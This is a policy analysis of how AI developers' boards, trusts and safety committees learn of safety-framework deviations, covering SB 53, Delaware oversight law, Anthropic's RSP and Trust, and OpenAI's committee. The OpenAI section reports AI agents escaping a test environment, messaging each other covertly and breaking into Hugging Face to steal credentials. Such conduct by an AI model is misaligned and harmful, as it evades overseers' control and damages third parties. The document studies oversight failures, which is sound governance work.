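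The state doesn't get a copy of these reports either. The Attorney General will learn of a deviation if an employee reports it directly, but the company's separate filings on incidents and internal risks don't have to mention it.

The penalties for breaking the whistleblower rules are also low. The $1 million fines don't cover a company that merely keeps staff reports from its directors, because they apply to listed violations under the Business and Professions Code, and section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in under 11 minutes. Employees can sue, and the court can award them lawyers' fees, but they would seldom know what the directors had received.

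A company's framework has to describe its internal governance practices. If the company chooses to include a promise to report deviations to its board and then doesn't report them, it has failed to comply with the framework and can face a $1 million penalty. Unfortunately, that risk also gives companies a reason to leave the promise out.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Delaware's rules on oversight come mainly from lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf. They start with the 1996 *Caremark* decision, which concerned a health-care company accused of making illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable for problems they didn't know about. Under later cases, directors act in bad faith if they set up no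 reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it or the warnings it produces, which lawyers call red flags.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this to Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received warnings for years. Inspectors had found condensation dripping into empty cartons and onto ice cream sandwich wafers, and tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings don't mention listeria, but they record that a manager told the board in September that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board met again on February 19, 2015, without discussing listeria,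 and the first recall came four days later.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections, and that managers briefed them on "operational issues". The court found this inadequate. Managers got the inspection results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important safety reports. The briefings were not enough, since managers probably mention some operational matter at every board meeting of every company. The court called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell because ice cream was essentially all it made. It let the case proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable, since at that stage it had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true.

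In September 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, refused to dismiss a similar case against Boeing's directors after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and that directors failed to respond properly to the first crash. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

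The Delaware Court of Chancery's January 2023 decision in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources had harassed employees himself and had ignored widespread sexual harassment, despite two rounds of coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a walkout in 30 cities. The judge held that officers must try in good faith to set up information systems and must report red flags in their areas to their superiors or the board.

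Officers usually decide which noncompliance records the board sees. If an officer hides a problem that the directors have no reason to suspect, the directors can rely on the officer in good faith. An officer who deliberately leaves a serious deviation out of the board's summary may therefore be the one in breach. Carelessness would not be enough, because officers, like directors, are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith.

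### Why summaries satisfy the duty and liability is rare

None of these cases requires a board to read raw logs. The Delaware Supreme Court criticised Blue Bell for not requiring managers to deliver key safety reports "or summaries of these reports", which implies that summaries would have been acceptable. It also cited *Caremark* for the principle that the right level of detail is "a question of business judgment". After a disaster, a judge can easily see which entry mattered, and it would be unfair to blame every director who had not picked it out beforehand.

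Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's records, including the raw entries, for any purpose reasonably related to the job. But the director has to ask, and one who has received only reassuring summaries will have little reason to do so.

Liability is rare because courts mostly consider whether directors tried to stay informed, not how well they did it. *Marchand* cites several cases that shareholders lost on this ground. In one, the company had paid $50 million in fines after employees broke banking rules, but its board had put considerable resources into compliance. In another, General Motors shareholders argued that the company's system for reporting risks to its board should have been better. They lost because the system existed, even though customers had died. The *Caremark* judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to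 win.

Shareholders also face a procedural barrier. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must usually show that too few directors could judge the matter impartially. The lower court thought the shareholders suing Blue Bell's managers were one director short of showing this. The Supreme Court disagreed because another director owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

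Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the judge dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' claims against the directors in March 2023. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive from Potential Caremark Liability* (2023) reports that he also dismissed the claims against the head of human resources, which he had allowed only weeks before. That earlier ruling established that officers have a duty of oversight, but it didn't lead to a finding against the officer in the case.

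An AI developer's board probably does need some regular report on the safety framework, because severe risks are so central to the business, but a fairly thin report may be enough to protect the directors. SB 53 could protect them further. Blue Bell's directors couldn't use food-safety rules as a defense because those rules were aimed at managers, whereas section 1107.1(e) requires reports to the board itself. Directors who receive them every quarter can point to a working system. But if the board receives an employee's report of a serious deviation and does nothing, shareholders can argue that it consciously ignored a red flag. That would be much harder to argue if the board had seen only a summary that left the warning out.

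### Board papers as evidence

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and they can use what they find to sue. Directors and their lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer hearing bad news in an oral briefing, which leaves less of a record than a written report. A director who receives a report in which an engineer calls a release reckless may reasonably worry that shareholders will quote it in a complaint years later.

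At Blue Bell, though, the shareholder obtained the board's minutes and argued that, because they didn't mention listeria, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. If the minutes had shown directors discussing the positive tests and ordering a plant to close for cleaning, the case against the board would have been far weaker. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) draws a similar lesson from Boeing, and advises boards to document their oversight in a form they can give shareholders on request. Directors who didn't know about a problem have a good defence if they had set up a reasonable system and it failed to tell them, but their ignorance counts against them if they never tried to set one up.

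Whether a document reaches the board has mattered more since 2025. Delaware's S.B. 21 limits most shareholder inspections to formal records such as minutes and papers that directors received for their decisions. A judge can still order a substitute if the company kept no minutes, though Corporate Compliance Insights described the bill as reducing judges' discretion. Shareholders are now fairly unlikely to obtain a raw entry that stays in a manager's files, but they may be able to obtain it if it is in the board's papers. This gives companies a reason not to share the entry with directors. Section 1107.1(e) still requires them to share reports that come through the anonymous channel, but not investigation files, approved exceptions or the rest of the log.

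## What Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive

Anthropic promises its board more than California requires. Section 1107.1(e) covers only reports that certain employees make through an anonymous channel, while Anthropic's rules cover any staff member's report of noncompliance with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). The rules are in version 3.4 of the RSP (2026), in force since July 8, and in a separate noncompliance reporting policy, which the company released to staff in February 2026 and published in March. Anthropic promises the board updates about these reports, but not the reports themselves. The RSP doesn't provide for such updates to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the Trust can elect most of the board.

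### From the employee to the board

Suppose an Anthropic engineer believes the company released a model before finishing a test the RSP required. The engineer can ask about it informally or make a formal report. Under the reporting policy, an informal conversation does not count as a report, so the company's duties to investigate, document and tell the board don't apply. That is reasonable for the many questions that rest on a misunderstanding, but it means the board may never learn that anyone was worried.

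The engineer can make a formal report through a hotline or to the company's Integrity and Compliance team. The hotline runs on NAVEX's platform, outside Anthropic's systems. People can use it from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and anonymous reporters get a password so they can log back in to answer questions.

Staff are supposed to leave technical details out of their reports, presumably because an outside vendor stores the reports. This protects secrets, but many deviations are technical. In a report on the missing elicitation techniques of 2024, for example, staff could have written only that some tests were weak. An investigator could find the details in the company's systems, but a director who later read the original report would learn little.

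By default, the report goes to the RSO, who was Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan when AIWI summarised an earlier version of the reporting policy. The engineer can instead choose the executive outside the RSO's chain of command. This safeguard is limited because the chief executive and the RSO jointly approve Risk Reports and the deployment plans that follow from them, and the alternative recipient may still report to someone who took part in the decision.

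The board member who must receive complaints about the RSO's conduct may not be independent of management either. AIWI reports that under the earlier policy such complaints went to Anthropic's president. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share offering, the president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board. The company could therefore meet the current rule without changing the recipient. A director elected by the Trust would be further from the decisions that staff are likely to complain about.

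Anthropic commits to investigating the report promptly, whoever receives it, though the RSP sets no deadline. If the investigation substantiates the report, the company must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

Anthropic must update its board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". If it substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It may also notify the public, but doesn't have to.

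The duty of prompt notice begins only once the company has reached a conclusion. If investigators need two months to confirm a serious accusation, the board may first hear of it in a quarterly update. The RSP doesn't define "material", and the company decides for itself what counts. None of the four shortfalls of 2024 would have required prompt notice, because Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The eleven months without biological classifiers are a harder case. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse but still raised its estimate of the risk, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the gap was material. If no employee had filed a report about the gap, neither duty would strictly have applied.

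In its quarterly updates, Anthropic could give directors every report in full, a paragraph about each, or a sentence such as "Staff made four reports and we substantiated one." Even that sentence would arguably keep the promise. If a report also falls under SB 53, directors have a stronger claim to see the report itself.

### How the duty to the board has changed

The first RSP, from September 2023, required the RSO to send the board and the Trust a quarterly report on the policy's implementation, noting any deficiencies. The RSO had to tell them sooner about any substantial failure. The RSO had to do both even if no employee had complained.

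By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the Responsible Scaling Officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends, but no longer required such updates to the Trust. It also committed the company to tracking and investigating potential noncompliance, whether or not someone had reported it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The changelog lists no change to noncompliance reporting in the four revisions since then, so the current reporting duty presumably dates from the rewrite.

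| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the regular update | Implementation, including any deficiencies | Substantial cases and overall trends | Reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Regular | Quarterly |
| Who provides it | The RSO | The RSO | Anthropic, with no named author |
| Who receives it | The board and the Trust | The board | The board |

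Version 3 made an important improvement to what the board receives. Under version 2.2, the RSO had to mention a case only if someone had judged it substantial. In the invented quarter described earlier, the triage team relabelled an employee's warning about a missing classifier as a known bug, which would probably have kept it off a list of substantial cases. Under version 3.4, the warning should appear in the next quarterly update if the employee used the formal channel.

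Anthropic also no longer promises the board an account of trends, although directors who keep the old updates can work out trends if each update gives the same details. It is harder for the board to make up for the narrower reporting duty, which now covers reports from staff and so may not include a missed test that an automated scan finds or the testing team routinely logs. Anthropic still promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and the annual procedural compliance review. These could find deviations that nobody reported, but the RSP doesn't expressly require the company to give the board the results.

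### The Trust and its power over directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the Trust because this corporate form lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders.

The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October 2026. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty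 since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, which it can do because it holds a special class of stock with no economic value. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held each seat in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trustees had given up their majority by leaving their fourth seat empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. This left the board split three to three, and the chief executive normally breaks a tie.

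### What the Trust receives

The current RSP requires Anthropic to send the Trust each Risk Report, with staff feedback on the draft, after the chief executive and the RSO approve the report. Anthropic must also share its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals for improving its protections.

Version 3.2 of the RSP, released in April 2026, added regular briefings for the trustees on model training, evaluations, protections and risk analyses. It also let the trustees request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. The board must consult the Trust before changing the RSP.

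The trustees can also block a decision in one situation. If a major reason for going ahead with a risky model is that rival models would pose much of the same risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

The internal feedback is probably the closest thing to a noncompliance record that the Trust receives. It can include objections that managers would have preferred to leave out, such as the complaint by Anthropic's own model that part of the August 2026 report was too reassuring. But feedback on a Risk Report is about what the report contains, so an employee who knows about a missed test that the report doesn't mention may have no occasion to bring it up.

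The RSP does not entitle the Trust to noncompliance reports, because its rules on those reports mention only the board. A briefing on protections might well cover a classifier that had stopped working, but the company decides what to include.

The Trust has a broader right under a separate agreement. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees have "a broad power to request any information or resources" reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

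Noncompliance records seem to fall well within this right. The Trust exists to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its public mission, and a record of broken safety commitments bears directly on that. Sending it would take little effort, and the company could redact customers' names. But the trustees have to ask, and they may not know there is anything to ask about. They could address this with a standing request for whatever the board receives each quarter.

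Anthropic must also give the Trust advance notice of some major decisions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. These notices could alert the trustees to a change of control, but they wouldn't cover a late evaluation.

The prospectus doesn't clearly add to this. Its cover describes the Trust's power to elect and remove directors but doesn't mention a right to noncompliance records. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement among the exhibits Anthropic filed with the prospectus on October 26. The agreement had been private until then, and loops had called for its publication. Any more specific right to noncompliance reports would have to come from that agreement or the separate one on access to information. If neither grants one, the trustees must rely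 on their general right to ask.

The table shows what the RSP itself requires Anthropic to send in five situations.

| What happens | To the board | To the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks informally about a possible violation | Nothing | Nothing |
| An employee files a report, and investigators don't substantiate it | Next quarterly update | Nothing |
| Investigators substantiate a report and find a material safety risk | Prompt notice | Nothing |
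| A scan finds a missed test, and nobody files a report | Nothing | Nothing |
| A protection departs in a noteworthy way from its description in a Risk Report | Usually the next Risk Report | Usually the next Risk Report |

### Deviations in Risk Reports

In the last of these situations, the Trust learns as much as the board does. When a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next Risk Report. That report must also explain how these affected the overall level of risk.

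Under this rule, Anthropic can depart from its description of a protection and still comply with the RSP, as long as it discloses any noteworthy departure. An employee who notices a departure may therefore have no noncompliance to report yet, and the matter may never appear in the board's quarterly update. However, a Risk Report has far more readers than a quarterly update because Anthropic publishes it.

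Anthropic publicly disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that a model's private reasoning had leaked into its training rewards. The account summarizes the case and includes one useful number, the share of training episodes affected. The Trust was entitled to the same report as the board.

The RSP doesn't require accounts like this to include the dates that mattered most in the invented log, such as when someone first noticed the problem. Anthropic also doesn't have to disclose whether an employee had already reported it or who decided that it was noteworthy. A trustee who wanted this information would have to request the underlying records.

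The missing contractor classifiers are a clearer example of practice departing from a stated protection. Anthropic's upward revision of its February risk estimate is the kind of correction the rule is meant to produce, and it would be more useful to a trustee than being told only that a filter had been off.

Trustees who rely on Risk Reports may learn of a deviation months after it happens. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and each covers its models and actions up to a date that may be 30 days before publication. If a protection failed the day after that date, and the next report came six months after the last, the trustees might not read about the failure for about seven months. They could learn of it sooner from a briefing, or from an analysis of a new model that Anthropic published between reports.

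Employees also read these reports and may notice when a description doesn't match what the company does. Until July 2026, the RSP required Anthropic to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share the full text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Those reasons are reasonable, but employees who receive the redacted version can't check the redacted descriptions against what the company does.

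### Should the Trust see the noncompliance records?

The trustees' lack of equity is a good reason to show them the records. Kahn reports that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the share sale might value it at more than $2 trillion. At those valuations, a deviation that delays a major release could cost shareholders a lot of money. A trustee would lose no money, so should find it easier to take an unwelcome record seriously.

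The trustees also need the records to do their main job well, which is deciding whether to keep the directors they elected. A director's response to bad news is among the best evidence of how good that director is. Suppose the board learned in March that managers had twice released models before finishing the required tests, and by September the board had done nothing. The trustees would have good grounds to replace some of the directors, but at present they might hear about it only from the directors themselves.

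Critics doubt that the Trust is independent enough for this role. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a senior job at the company adds to the worry, because a trustee who hopes for a similar offer has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee.

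The trustees' lack of time and expertise may be a bigger problem. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, and Stubbs is a professor at Harvard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four built their reputation in that field. Stubbs, who led a project to observe supernovas, can presumably follow an argument about whether a test measured what it was meant to. The trustees can request resources as well as information, so they might be able to hire a technical adviser to help the others.

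Critics most strongly question the Trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders dislike. Morley and colleagues confirm that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, though the required majority grows over time. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Just before the share sale closes, Anthropic will give a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters to a company controlled by its seven co-founders. That share carries no vote on the directors the Trust elects, so it doesn't by itself take away the Trust's main power.

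Others consider the Trust strong. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, describes it as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The two views are compatible. The trustees can probably get their way in an ordinary disagreement, such as one over a classifier, because few stockholders would bother to organise a large majority against them. But they might well lose a fight over whether to halt the company's most profitable model.

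The Trust's weak formal power is also a better reason not to rely on it to stop a dangerous release than to keep the records from it. A trustee who reads about a serious deviation can question the directors or request an external review of the Risk Report, and neither requires winning a vote. The trustees can also speak publicly, as they do in the commentary that ends Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series on how well the company is serving its mission. Their praise or criticism there would carry more weight if they had seen the noncompliance records.

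Having a second reader could also make it less clear who is responsible. Delaware law makes directors responsible for overseeing the company, but they might relax if they assumed the trustees were watching, and the trustees might assume the board had dealt with anything serious. Anthropic could reduce this risk by sending the trustees the board's quarterly update a few weeks after the board receives it, with a record of what the directors did about it. The board would then be responsible for getting the problem fixed, and the Trust for judging how well the board had done so. Complaints about a director should go to the trustees at once, because otherwise the accused director could help write the response the trustees read.

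## Safety committees and access to records at OpenAI and other developers

Anthropic's trustees would have to ask to see a noncompliance record. At OpenAI, a director once asked for the record behind something the chief executive had told the board, and the record didn't match what he had said. OpenAI has since created a safety committee that can stop a release, but the committee chair's main right to information is to receive whatever the company gives its board.

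### Three approvals and a test in India

In late 2022 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint safety board to review models before release. OpenAI's directors were a separate group and relied on managers to tell them what the safety board had decided.

According to *The Optimist*, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's account, states that Altman misrepresented the approvals and failed to disclose that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India.

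The *New Yorker* published more about the India test in April 2026. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine without telling users and without clearance from the joint safety board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. If so, Microsoft, not OpenAI, bypassed the review, and OpenAI's failure was not telling its directors. Hagey writes that they found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

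Toner first made her complaint public on a podcast in 2024. She accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*). She also said a board can't function when it distrusts the chief executive who is its "main source of information about the company" (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

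Former directors repeated some of this under oath in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley testified that she had worried Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to his firing.

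OpenAI's later directors dispute the former directors' account. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, and Larry Summers, then a member, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the firing and rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding bears on whether the board should have fired him, but it doesn't establish how many of the three enhancements had approval.

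Altman may also have misremembered, or counted an informal yes as an approval. A director who asks for the record doesn't have to decide whether the chief executive is lying, because a dated list of the safety board's decisions would show whether it approved a feature.

Toner could check Altman's statement because it was specific. If he had told the board only that the safety reviews were going well, she would have had nothing to look up. Spoken summaries are often that vague, and they leave little to compare with later events. Even one written sentence in the board papers, such as "The safety board has approved all three features", would have given directors a claim to hold managers to.

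Asking for proof would not have revealed the India test, though, because managers had not mentioned it. To notice an omission, the directors would have needed to compare a complete list of where anyone was using the model with a list of approvals. Without both lists, they depended on an employee who was willing to speak up.

Even a director who had confirmed all three approvals would have known only that the reviews took place, not whether they were any good. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

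### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on the risks of powerful AI, according to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI removed managers from the committee and made Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. The other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

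OpenAI said at the time that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release. These are all summaries, and they mainly cover whether models are safe, not whether the company followed its own rules.

OpenAI's safety framework, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, was still in force in September 2026. Under it, management decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. The safety committee can review those decisions and require reports from management. OpenAI also promises to track and investigate potential noncompliance, whether or not an employee reports it. This is broader than Anthropic's current reporting duty, which covers only what staff report. But OpenAI doesn't promise to send the results to the committee,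 so the committee may have to ask for them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The campaign also found nothing in the newer document equivalent to the earlier commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability.

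OpenAI, like Anthropic, has two documents, and breaking a promise that appears only in the older one may not violate SB 53. A compliance team that logged only legal violations would therefore omit some of the broken promises the committee most needs to know about.

Outsiders have found one possible deviation by reading OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, and by September 2026 it had gone 17 months without an update. OpenAI may have reviewed it on time and changed nothing, which the wording allows. A dated entry in the company's records would show whether the review took place on time.

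A more serious gap was that the existing framework sets out no safeguards for models with a critical level of capability. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra, a model in development, as having critical cyber capabilities before it had done so. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new safeguards, promised to revise the framework, and took steps to slow training in the meantime. That response was sensible, but the safeguards should already have been in place.

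Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best public evidence of how the committee works in practice. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. On many other occasions it had asked for more information before a final review, which also caused delays. He said the company didn't push back.

This gives the committee an advantage over Anthropic's trustees, because a manager who wants to release a model next week has a strong reason to answer the committee's questions quickly. The advantage is weaker when no release is pending, such as when a company is testing a model internally.

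### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, negotiated conditions for not opposing it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the safety committee a committee of the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the cost to stockholders.

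According to Fortune (2025), Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed what the committee could already do. However, they did expand his access to information. As chair, he sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, plus any other information it gives the board about AI safety and security.

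No clause mentions noncompliance records, and the chair's right gives him only the information the board itself has. In 2022, he would have heard Altman's statement about the three approvals but would not have learned about India, because the board hadn't heard about it either.

SB 53 helps here because Kolter should receive any staff report that the Act requires the company to share with its directors. The other committee members should receive it because they are company directors. To learn of other deviations, the committee depends on managers to report them or has to ask about them itself.

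A clause in the memorandum also requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, research and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The clause doesn't list compliance logs, but the committee could plausibly use it to get the log and an engineer to help read it. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right, since Anthropic can refuse some of their requests.

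In a dispute with the company's board, though, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors would be on both sides. Not For Private Gain found that in September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI has one year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the nonprofit's board. About a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named the second. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

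The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. A few part-time directors could read a short raw log themselves, but they would need someone to sort the entries in a long one, and at present that person would probably work for the managers whose decisions it records.

The attorneys general also gained some access for themselves. Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The safety committee has no such duty. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission, and the attorney general could presumably raise departures from OpenAI's framework at the meetings. OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but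 the attorney general may not hear of a departure from the framework.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

There had been signs of trouble for more than two months. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, includes these:

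| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |

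During an ordinary repair to rebuild the crashed service, OpenAI's engineers accidentally wiped the agents' message board, which destroyed some of the raw evidence.

The *New York Times* reported on September 29 that employees had warned about security months before the breach. Duball summarises the story in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Company emails showed that executives had wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, and that staff concerns went unheeded.

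Duball's summary doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. Earlier that month, Not For Private Gain wrote that it didn't know whether anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's previous failures to contain its models, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the breach. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee should therefore learn what the warnings were, but they would have been much more useful to it in June.

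A quarterly report might not have helped. If the company had sent one on June 30, the June 27 activity could have appeared as a single item, with a note that responders had looked at the activity and decided not to stop it. The server crash would not have appeared until the report at the end of September, two months after the public found out.

The committee might also have missed the warnings even if it had full access to the noncompliance log. A crashed server looks like an engineering problem, and an email asking for better security may never lead to a formal deviation report. The committee could ask for a list of the safety warnings that managers had considered and decided not to act on, with their reasons. At a company the size of OpenAI, most of those decisions will be right, and no part-time committee could re-examine them all. But three related warnings in a few weeks would be fairly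 easy to spot on such a list, however the company had labelled them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the frameworks they published in 2025, three other large developers mostly left oversight to people inside the company. Google DeepMind asked its internal AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company implemented its framework. Meta gave a leadership team the power to approve a model, demand more tests or require more protections. xAI said it intended to name "risk owners", each responsible for handling particular risks, and that employees could take concerns about imminent threats to government agencies.

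None of these arrangements guarantees that a director will hear about a deviation. An internal council may well understand the tests better than a director would, and it can act faster, but its members work for the same executives who want to release the model.

SB 53's anonymous channel partly makes up for this at Google, which the Act almost certainly covers. But Google's directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and a video site, so they have far more to attend to besides a late evaluation than Anthropic's directors do. Delaware's duty of oversight is probably also weaker at Google, because AI safety is less central to its business.

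### The White House accord

On September 29, the day of the *New York Times* story, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*.

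*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should oversee these checks and make sure the company fixes any problems.

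The accord would give board committees more than one source of information. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the committee is to "receive reports" from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors. If OpenAI's directors had received such reports in 2022, they would have depended less on Altman, because the people who ran the safety reviews could have told them directly which features had approval.

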